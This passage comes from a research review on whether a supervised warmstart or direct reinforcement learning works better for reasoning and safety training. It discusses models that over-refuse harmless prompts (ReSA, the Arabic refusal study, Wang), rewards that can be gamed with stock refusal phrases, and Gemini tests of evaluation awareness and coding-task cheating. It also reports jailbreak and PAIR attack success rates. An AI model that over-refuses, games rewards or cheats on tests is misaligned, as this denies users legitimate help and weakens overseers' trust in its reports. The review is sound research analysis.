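Coverage fell by 67% in the PPO run and by 43% in the GRPO run, while single-attempt accuracy rose. But the 67% fall is measured from the peak at step 50, when coverage had more than tripled, and coverage finished slightly above where it began. Zhou and Li chose step 50 as the baseline because fewer than 3% of the pretrained model's answers were in a valid format. RL therefore first made many solutions reachable, partly by teaching the model the format, but the model stopped reaching most of them as training continued.

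The model also lost variety on puzzles it could still solve. On the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 56% to 29%. By step 275, the model no longer solved another 33 puzzles, even with 2,048 attempts each. It gave no readable answer to any of these 33 in the main test, so some of that loss may be a formatting failure.

Zhou and Li measured how much less likely valid solutions became during training and found that most of the drop came at the start of a solution. The drop per token was 16 times larger before the first arithmetic operation than after it in the PPO run, and 11 times larger in the GRPO run. When they supplied only the first number and operation, as in "Let me try: 4 *", the final PPO model completed a valid solution with that opening 21% of the time, compared with 2% without the hint. The model could still finish many solutions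 it no longer started, which may also help explain why POPE's hints work.

More remained for openings that had once been more common. For 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 later samples, the hint led to a valid solution 53% of the time. In a broader set of 276 unused openings, it did so 9% of the time.

### Whether a broad warmstart protects the final model

Zhou and Li also started RL from a model whose output they had deliberately made more varied. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on 8,000 puzzles, each with up to four solutions chosen to begin differently. Coverage reached 71%, compared with 47% for a model trained on one solution per puzzle. They then trained the varied model with GRPO for 500 steps. Its token entropy averaged only 0.085 nats over the last 100 steps, which they take as a sign that its output had narrowed again. They don't report its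 coverage after RL, so it could still have finished with more solutions than a model from a narrower start.

On ordinary maths problems, some models kept their variety through RL. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in each solution, averaged over six benchmarks. Direct RL on Qwen2.5-7B lowered this entropy from 1.06 to 0.74 nats. In the Olmo 3 family, which had a large SFT stage and preference tuning before RL, entropy was 1.19 nats after SFT and 1.14 after RL, while pass@1 rose from 45% to 61%. The first calculations of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model also stayed about as varied after RL.

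These comparisons suggest that a heavy warmstart need not lead to severe narrowing during RL. They don't show that it prevents narrowing, because the models also differ in pretraining and RL recipe. Zhou and Li compare the Olmo models only from the end of SFT onwards, so they miss any diversity lost during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues, who measured from the pretrained model, found a large overall loss of diversity.

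### The headroom hypothesis

One possible explanation for these mixed results is how much RL can still teach the model. If several starting points already solve most of the problems the model could learn to solve, RL gets a useful signal from all of them and they should converge. If success is rare, the starting point may determine whether the model begins to learn at all.

This is a hypothesis, but it follows naturally from how GRPO learns. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5% increases the share of useful groups of eight from 0.8% to 34%, while raising it from 40% to 50% increases that share only from 98% to 99%.

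Shen's results fit the first case. All three models solved about 70% of the test problems within 16 attempts before RL, and Shen suggests that the task left little room for differences between them. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) include the same starting model in a broader comparison. They trained four vision-language models with and without SFT before RL, using both GRPO and DAPO, a variant that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over four visual maths benchmarks.

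| Starting model | Score before training | Gain from adding SFT before GRPO | Gain from adding SFT before DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The warmstart helped the strongest model least, as the hypothesis predicts. This could also be because the SFT examples came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 32-billion-parameter version, so the strongest model was learning partly from its own answers and had less to gain. The experiment also compares training with and without a warmstart, rather than a varied warmstart with a narrow one.

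Code generation in languages with little training data is an example of the second case. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) reports that without SFT, most sampled programs contained syntax errors and GRPO made little progress. After SFT, the programs ran and some passed more tests than others, which gave RL something to reinforce. But a low success rate doesn't always prevent learning, since Bansal and colleagues found that direct RL worked on some seeds even at a very early checkpoint.

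More SFT may also make little difference beyond a certain point. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran RL from four checkpoints of one SFT run. Generalisation after RL jumped once SFT had reached about 2,000 steps and peaked at around 3,000. The model had nearly memorised the examples after another 1,000 steps, but this extra training neither helped much nor hurt.

Similarly, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL helped most when pretraining included some hard problems but not many. RL then raised pass@128 on still harder problems by more than 22 points. The gain was modest when pretraining had already covered such problems well. This experiment varied pretraining, so it supports the idea of headroom but not any particular length of warmstart.

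### Results that the hypothesis does not explain

The experiment by Aphale and Liu seems to fit the hypothesis only in part. Their DeepSeek-Coder checkpoints all began RL with a pass@1 of at least 35% and finished close together, while their Qwen checkpoints began at 15–19% and spread far apart during training. But the Qwen checkpoint that did worst had the highest pass@1 of the five before RL. All five Qwen checkpoints also solved a similar share of problems within 64 attempts (90–93%).

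The starting success rate therefore doesn't predict on its own whether models will converge. In the worst Qwen run, success became rare only after RL had begun. A better version of the hypothesis would be about how often the model succeeds throughout RL, which also depends on how it responds to the updates.

Other studies found that differences between starting points persisted or grew:

- Zeng and colleagues gave a pretrained model different amounts of SFT on general conversations. Ten steps made little difference to the result after RL, but more than 20 steps substantially reduced it, even though a full epoch would have taken nearly 800. They ran RL for at most 100 iterations, so the models might have converged later.
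- *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens. Among models with one to five epochs of SFT, the one-epoch model began RL with a lower reward and finished with the highest.
- *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) found the best results after eight to ten epochs of SFT. From the tenth epoch, RL reduced the model's average error, measured in edits to the correct code structure, from 29.2 to 23.0. From the fourth epoch, the error fell only from 31.7 to 30.5.

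The last two studies reached different conclusions about how much SFT is best, but in both of them the starting point still affected the results after RL. The code-compliance result could fit the hypothesis if the fourth-epoch model had learned too little for RL to build on. The screen-navigation result is harder to explain this way, because the model with the lower initial reward learned faster.

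The evidence that RL struggles when success is very rare is stronger than the evidence that models otherwise converge. One could test both claims by running RL from the same light and heavy checkpoints on an easy and a hard set of problems, with several seeds for each. If both claims are right, the resulting models should differ little after RL on the easy set and a lot after RL on the hard set.

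### Preserving variety during reinforcement learning

Some researchers try to stop RL from narrowing the model, whatever its starting point. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, propose a method called ExPPO that gives unusual responses more credit. It changes each rollout's advantage A to

A + λ|A|gu

where λ is 0.2 in the main experiments and u lies between −1 and 1. A positive u means that the response was less likely than the group's average, after adjusting for length. The weight g depends on the share of rollouts that succeeded. For unusual responses it equals the failure rate, and for common ones it equals the success rate. ExPPO then rescales the advantages to keep their total size about the same.

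When two answers in a group of eight are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of 1.73. If one is unusual (u = 0.76) and the other common (u = −0.76), ExPPO changes their advantages to about 1.93 and 1.66 before rescaling. Correct answers still have positive advantages and wrong answers negative ones, so the method doesn't reward a wrong answer for being unusual.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems and measured how often it found a correct answer within a fixed number of attempts. Averaged over four maths benchmarks, the success rate was 44.9% before RL, 38.1% after GRPO and 46.1% after ExPPO. On a separate set of safety questions, the rate fell from 84.1% to 32.3% after GRPO but was 83.7% after ExPPO. These figures come from one training run per method.

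Another test used puzzles with several correct answers to check whether a model's correct answers varied. On puzzles that both models solved at least twice, two correct answers from the ExPPO model differed 51% of the time, compared with 34% for GRPO. This is better evidence of variety than the number of distinct correct answers, because a more accurate model has more chances to find new ones. A competing method, REPO-R, was about as varied as ExPPO on this test, though less accurate.

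Methods like this could make the warmstart's length matter less by slowing the loss of uncommon solutions. But ExPPO can only redistribute credit among responses that the model samples, so it has none to redistribute if a long warmstart has made every rollout fail. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tries to address part of this limit by replaying solutions during training, balanced across types. It also found that a stronger penalty for drifting from a reference model preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8.

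Jin and colleagues started all their methods from the same checkpoint, so their results don't show whether ExPPO reduces the effect of warmstart length. Aphale and Liu's drift penalty did not help their longest warmstart, and it lowered peak pass@10 for their shortest from 82.4% to 68.4%. The gap between the two shrank from 30 points to 22, but only because the penalty lowered pass@10 more for the shorter warmstart. A better-tuned penalty or a method such as ExPPO might do better.

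## Safety training with and without a warmstart

Most of the experiments described so far used mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. Researchers disagree about how far the results apply to safety training, because a safety reward makes different behaviours easy to find than a reward for correct answers does.

### Why exploration differs in safety training

Success rates in maths are often too close to 0 for GRPO to learn from, but in safety training they are more often too close to 1. A hard maths problem usually has one correct answer, which most rollouts miss, whereas a harmful request has many acceptable responses, and an instruction-tuned model can already write the simplest, a refusal. If a model responds safely to a harmful prompt 97% of the time, 22% of groups of eight rollouts include at least one unsafe response. At 99.9%, fewer than 1% do.

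Models learn to refuse so easily that even a very short supervised stage can make them refuse too much. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned five models only on refusals. Three refused over 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two did so by the thirtieth, so stopping early helps little. Mixing in harmless examples worked better. With the selected mixtures, the models refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones. The TARS warmstart also used only harmful prompts, but its examples contained long reasoning before the answer, and the resulting model refused less than before.

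Variety is useful when it lets a model occasionally solve a maths problem it would otherwise never solve, but it can also do harm if the model occasionally answers a dangerous request, because an attacker can keep asking. The pass@k formula gives the attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer in k attempts. If the chance per attempt, p, is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time.

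RL still needs some unsafe rollouts during training, since it can only discourage responses the model samples. A developer wants a mix of safe and unsafe responses to harmful prompts at the start of RL and only safe ones at the end. For ambiguous and harmless prompts, the usual argument for varied outputs still applies, because many partial or careful answers lie between full compliance and flat refusal.

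### Training safety reasoning by RL alone

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models to reason about safety without a supervised stage. The training needed only a harmful or harmless label for each prompt and fewer than 200 steps of PPO. Three of the four starting models were instruction-tuned, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-3B, was only pretrained.

The reward has three parts:

- Any response earns a reward for putting its safety reasoning and its answer in the right tags.
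- A refusal earns a reward if the prompt is harmful and loses the same amount if it is harmless. A program detects refusals by looking for stock phrases.
- On harmless prompts, a reward model scores the answers in each group, and answers that beat the group's average earn a bonus.

If half of the prompts are harmful, a model that refuses everything gains as much reward on the harmful prompts as it loses on the harmless ones, and it also misses the helpfulness bonus. Including harmless prompts therefore removes the incentive that led TARS to give short refusals when its RL used only harmful prompts.

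On harmful prompts, though, the reward favours uniform answers. A reply that avoids the danger but contains no stock phrase gets no more reward than a harmful one. The reward also doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so the reasoning can stay varied only if the variation doesn't change the answer.

The main comparison is with SCoT, which uses SFT to teach a model safety reasoning. The last column covers harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

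| Starting model | Training | WildGuardTest jailbreaks that succeeded | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 31.6% | 67.7% | 88.9% |
| | SCoT | 9.4% | 8.6% | 74.9% |
| | AlphaAlign | 6.4% | 4.6% | 91.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 14.0% | 10.8% | 88.9% |
| | SCoT | 11.3% | 0.8% | 76.8% |
| | AlphaAlign | 2.4% | 0.6% | 91.3% |
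| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 27.1% | 44.4% | 96.3% |
| | SCoT | 2.5% | 0.2% | 89.4% |
| | AlphaAlign | 0.3% | 0.2% | 93.1% |

RL alone matched or beat SFT on every measure in the table, and beat it by a wide margin on harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues also report that RL alone reduced unnecessary refusals, but this was true only of the two smaller models. The share of harmless prompts that the 7-billion-parameter model answered fell by three percentage points. With Circuit Breaker, a method that interrupts harmful output by changing the model's internal representations, the same model answered 98.9% of harmless prompts.

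The effect on general ability was mixed too. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.4 and 2.9 points for the Qwen models but fell by 8.3 points for Llama. All three models did better on AlpacaEval's open-ended questions and slightly worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### What AlphaAlign's prompt does in place of a warmstart

AlphaAlign has no warmstart, but its prompt template has much of the same effect. The template instructs the model to evaluate the question's safety before answering, specifies the tags for each part, and suggests a refusal ("Sorry, I can't comply") for unsafe questions. Zhang and colleagues explain that this raises the probability of a correct response at the start and makes early sampling more efficient, which is also the usual reason for running a warmstart.

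AlphaAlign's experiment is close to the direct-RL run that the TARS study lacked. It suggests that an instruction-tuned model of 3 billion parameters can learn to reason about safety if prompted to. TARS started from a model half that size and used different rewards, so the result may not transfer to it exactly. AlphaAlign also has no run with SFT before RL, so it doesn't show whether a warmstart would have improved the outcome.

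The pretrained Qwen2.5-3B is a harder test because it had no instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues dropped the helpfulness bonus for this run. The model began to recognise harmful requests early in training, then refused fewer and fewer harmless prompts. It ended up safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But pretrained Qwen2.5 models already answer questions readily, and the template again included instructions on what to do, so a model trained only on ordinary text might not do as well.

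Zhang and colleagues support their claim that the safety reasoning is deep by measuring the probability of certain words early in a response. Words such as "illegal" became more likely, and words that often open a harmful answer, such as "here", became less likely. The template alone would tend to have this effect because it puts a safety assessment first, so the results under attack are more convincing evidence.

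### SFT and RL on the same prompts

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT and RL on models that already reasoned at length. The SFT models trained on responses from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The RL models used the same prompts but generated their own responses, which a general-purpose reward model scored. The evaluations included AttaQ, which scores the harmlessness of responses to adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies forbid.

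| Starting model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| | RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| | RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

RL produced safer models than SFT in every comparison, but SFT alone achieved most of the gain. SFT took only roughly 20 updates (five passes through about 1,000 examples in batches of 256), so its checkpoints would have been natural light warmstarts for RL. However, Jia and colleagues ran RL only from the original models. They also did not test how often the models refused harmless prompts, so some of RL's lead on AIR-Bench could be due to extra caution.

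One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses. It had already learned the habit of reasoning that the TARS warmstart was meant to teach, so RL on it is direct only in that no safety examples came first.

The third starting model, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, has a different architecture and pretraining. SFT on STAR-1 raised its AttaQ score by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. RL, however, improved Granite's score in most categories of harm. Jia and colleagues found that the STAR-1 responses were less probable under the Granite model, which suggests that the examples suited it poorly. But Granite also started out safer, so it had less room to improve.

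The choice of examples mattered at least as much as the choice between SFT and RL. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on another dataset, SafeChain, lowered its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. A third dataset, R2D-R1, barely changed safety but cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 74.2% to 60.1%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the idea that the fit between the examples and the model matters. SFT on safety examples rewritten to resemble the model's own output preserved more reasoning ability than SFT on the originals, with similar or better safety.

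### Entropy on unsafe and mathematical prompts

Jia and colleagues also examined whether RL had narrowed the model. They gave the DeepSeek-derived starting model and its two trained versions the same reasoning text, written by the starting model, and measured the entropy of each model's next-token prediction at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", where reasoning often changes direction. They report entropy in bits (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

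| Model | Unsafe prompts (AttaQ) | Maths problems (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| After SFT | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| After RL | 0.09 | 3.00 |

They conclude that RL suppresses exploratory reasoning on unsafe prompts while preserving it in maths. Developers would want this selective narrowing, since a model that keeps reconsidering a dangerous request has more chances to comply. But SFT produced most of the same suppression on unsafe prompts. The two methods differ more on maths, where SFT lowered entropy by 0.39 bits and RL by 0.12 bits.

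Jia and colleagues link the larger drop to weaker reasoning after SFT. Their accuracy figures don't support this for AIME, where the SFT model scored slightly higher than the starting model. The SFT model did lose accuracy on science questions, but they did not measure entropy on those questions. They also took their measurements on text generated by the starting model, so the results don't show how varied each trained model's own responses were.

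### ReSA and deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, is an early example of using SFT and then RL to teach safety reasoning. The SFT examples include explicit reasoning about written safety rules before each answer, so that the model learns to apply the rules without having them in the prompt. Later methods also train the model to reason before answering, but change what it reasons about.

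In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft a short summary of the answer they would give, check it against safety policies, and only then answer or refuse. They argue that a disguised harmful request is easier to recognise from the answer it would lead to. One version, ReSA-SFT, was trained by supervised fine-tuning on 80,000 examples. The other, ReSA-RL, started from an instruction-tuned model and was trained with GRPO on the same prompts, with added instructions to follow the format.

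The table shows the share of harmful responses avoided under a range of jailbreaks, the share of harmless prompts answered on two tests, and the average score on maths, coding and general knowledge. The second of the two tests, WJ-Eval, uses harmless prompts worded to look like jailbreaks.

| Starting model | Training | Harm avoided | XSTest | WJ-Eval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
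| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 65.3% | 93.6% | 99.2% | 61.9% |
| | SFT | 95.8% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 59.8% |
| | RL | 99.6% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 53.0% | 94.4% | 99.2% | 78.0% |
| | SFT | 95.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 75.5% |
| | RL | 99.3% | 99.6% | 88.8% | 76.1% |

RL again gave the safest models, but it also made them more likely to refuse harmless prompts that looked like attacks. The Qwen model refused 11% of these after RL, compared with under 2% after SFT. RL did better than SFT on the plainly worded harmless questions in XSTest, so averaging over the two kinds of prompt would hide this difference.

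RL also used much more computation. It made ten passes through the prompts with eight rollouts each, or about 6.4 million rollouts, while SFT made two passes through fixed responses. SFT on just 500 of the examples, repeated for 15 epochs, achieved most of the safety gain from using all 80,000. It raised Qwen's average safety under four test conditions from 0.49 to 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the full set. Cao and colleagues did not run RL from the 500-example checkpoint.

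The researchers' reward scheme suggests why an SFT model might even be a poor starting point for RL. For a harmful prompt, a rollout earns 0.1 for the format, 0.45 for a safe summary and 0.45 for a safe final answer. A rollout that drafts a harmful summary and then refuses still earns 0.55. The SFT examples teach this behavior, because an uncensored model wrote the drafts for harmful prompts and the researchers kept only the unsafe ones. RL from the SFT checkpoint would have to train this behavior out. RL from the instruction-tuned model produced summaries that were mostly safe under attack.

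Cao and colleagues also built their own SFT version of deliberative alignment from the same prompts, with reasoning about the request instead of a draft answer. On two kinds of attack, this model avoided harm 90.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for ReSA-SFT and 99.2% for ReSA-RL. Switching from SFT to RL made a bigger difference here than switching from reasoning about the request to reasoning about a draft answer.

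### Adding a warmstart before safety RL

None of these comparisons between SFT and RL shows what happens when a developer runs one after the other. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to look up safety rules with a tool when a request seemed to need it. As a check on their method, they also trained ordinary reasoning models without the tool, either by RL alone or by SFT followed by RL, using the same RL prompts in both cases.

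RL alone left a safety gap of more than 10 percentage points at all three model sizes. SFT followed by RL closed the gap but ranked last of the four methods on general reasoning, so the warmstart made the models safer but weakened other abilities. The researchers blame examples containing recited safety rules, which they think lead a model to match requests to rules and refuse. Their main warmstart used about 3,500 examples for three epochs. They did not try a shorter one, which might avoid the loss.

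The prompt may partly explain why RL alone fell short here but worked well in AlphaAlign. In a separate test without training, Wang and colleagues added one sentence to the system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to answer questions that break regulations. Its safety score rose from 65.7% to 77.9%, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 12.5%. A prompt can evidently produce some of the caution that a warmstart would teach, and AlphaAlign's template is far more explicit than one sentence. The two studies also used different models and rewards, so this explanation needs a direct test.

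With the tool, a form of RL applied after SFT greatly reduced unnecessary refusals. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they fell from 16.3% to 6.0% on average, while safety rose from 96.0% to 98.9%. Most of that fall came from one benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, and the training data included prompts from a related OR-Bench set. On XSTest, the rate fell less, from 13.6% to 7.6%.

Sun and colleagues tested a much lighter warmstart for SAVeR². They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with and without the warmstart and kept the rest of the training the same.

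| RL step | Training reward with warmstart | Training reward without |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.748 | 0.422 |
| 60 | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.887 | 0.719 |

The standard SAVeR² warmstart makes one pass through 100 examples in batches of up to 128, so it updates the model only once, at a learning rate of 0.000001. If this test used the same settings, the early lead is surprisingly large for such a small change to the model. The lead shrank by step 60 but had grown again by step 100, so direct RL was not clearly catching up.

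Sun and colleagues report only training rewards for this comparison. The model gets part of the reward for assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, which all the warmstart examples do. The warmstarted model could get a higher reward by copying the examples, without being any harder to attack. Testing both models on jailbreaks and harmless prompts at the end of training would show whether the warmstarted model behaves better.

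The ordering was the same on a narrower task, classifying hateful and propagandistic memes. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that GRPO brought limited benefits without SFT first. The model then had to learn the output format and the category boundaries at the same time. However, a classifier needs exact labels, so this is weak evidence about a model that answers users.

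### How small rewards can remove a behaviour

The tool experiments also show how easily a safety reward can end exploration. Wang and colleagues wanted their model to consult the rules less often on sensitive but harmless prompts, so they tried a penalty of 0.1 when it did, compared with a reward of 1.5 for a good answer. Within 50 steps, the model had stopped consulting the rules on these prompts altogether.

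GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards probably contributed. Suppose all eight rollouts give a good answer, and four of them consult the rules. The rewards are 1.4 and 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the gap between the rewards were 1.5 instead of 0.1. When every response is acceptable, the model learns only from minor preferences in the reward.

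Without the penalty, by contrast, ordinary GRPO made the model consult the rules more and more. The researchers balanced exploration by giving rarer behaviour more weight. If six of eight rollouts consult the rules and two answer directly, their method multiplies the advantages of the six by about 0.85 and those of the two by about 1.46. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model's average reasoning accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 76.5% under GRPO. Safety hardly changed, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.4% to 6.0%.

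Safety also depends on what the reward covers. Sun and colleagues compared SAVeR², which scores the reasoning as well as the answer, with standard GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Models trained with either method usually gave safe final answers, scoring near 99% on one benchmark. On the same benchmark's measure of safe reasoning, SAVeR² scored 77.9% and GRPO 27.3%. The methods differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with RL leaving unsafe reasoning unchanged as long as the answer earns the reward.

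### Evidence that SFT shapes safety more than RL does

In mid-2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reported that pretraining and SFT, rather than RL, seem to account for most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant behaviour. The company's interpretability team ran SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using the Gemini data mixture, and compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through RL and other training.

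The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly. The tests covered unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, decisions in alignment dilemmas, awareness of being evaluated, and cheating on a coding task. The team also used automated graders to look for various behaviours in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The team had not expected this similarity and now plans to intervene more at the SFT stage.

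The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a warmstart only prepares a model for RL to shape its behaviour. But the team cautions that it may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. One reader objected that Gemini's safety RL may be weak, in which case the similarity reflects one company's training rather than a general limit of RL. Another asked how much of the behaviour was already present after pretraining, but the comparison has no pretrained-only results that would show this.

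There is also no Gemini model trained by direct RL. In the experiment, the later stages changed little after this particular SFT stage. This could be because SFT had left RL few alternatives to reinforce, or because RL was rewarding other things. AlphaAlign and ReSA show that RL can change safety behaviour a great deal when the reward targets it. These results are compatible with Gemini's, since a method that can change a behaviour may not have done so in a given product.

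Even if SFT does set the behaviour, removing bad examples may not fix it. Google DeepMind's follow-up paper, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that this kind of filtering often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three traits that the SFT-only Gemini models had and other models did not, including negative emotion and confusion about dates. A warmstart can apparently pass on habits that are hard to trace to particular examples.

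### Safety behaviour that RL wore away

A medical experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) had a different outcome. It used SFT to teach an agent a protocol for handling prescription refill requests, then ran RL. The agent could question the patient before deciding. Higher scores are better.

| Training | All cases | High-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 |
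| SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 |
| SFT, then RL with credit assignment | 0.415 | 0.043 |

SFT made the agent more careful with high-risk patients, but it also led the agent to ask too many questions in routine cases. RL cut the number of questions and raised the overall score, but left the agent worse on high-risk cases than it was before any training. The second RL method, which is designed to identify the steps that earned the reward, kept the high-risk score near its SFT level at an early checkpoint, but the score later fell.

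The reward favoured efficiency, and most of the available gain was in routine cases. A longer warmstart might have made the careful behaviour more durable, but the experiment doesn't test that. The results show that a developer who selects a safety checkpoint by average reward could pick one that has lost the behaviour SFT was meant to teach.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published safety study appears to have compared direct RL, a light warmstart and a heavy warmstart while keeping the RL stage the same. The table shows which parts of this comparison each study includes.

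| Study | Direct RL | SFT, then RL | Different amounts of SFT before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (TARS) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (AlphaAlign) | Yes | No | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Cao and colleagues (ReSA) | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sun and colleagues (SAVeR²) | Yes, training reward only | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | No | Yes, production models | No |

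Combining the rows can't fill the gap, because the studies use different starting models, prompts and rewards. Only TARS varied the strength of the warmstart, and only the Wang and SAVeR² studies compared a warmstart with no warmstart. Their results favour some SFT, at least for safety scores and training reward. AlphaAlign's results suggest that a detailed prompt might work in place of SFT.

The choice of SFT checkpoint probably matters in safety training, as it does in maths. *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues) studied preference training, which developers use to make models safe and helpful. It found that the checkpoint substantially affected the final model, and that the usual choice, the one with the lowest validation loss, often failed. Exploration may not explain this effect, since most preference training uses fixed pairs of responses.

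A matched study would have to give every model the same prompt template during RL. Without a template, the direct-RL model would have to discover the format by chance, and a warmstart could perform better just by teaching the format. If the template were as detailed as AlphaAlign's, any remaining advantage would have to come from something else the warmstart examples taught. The final tests should sample several responses to each prompt and report results separately for harmful, ambiguous and plainly harmless prompts, because a model can gain useful variety on one kind while becoming less safe on another.
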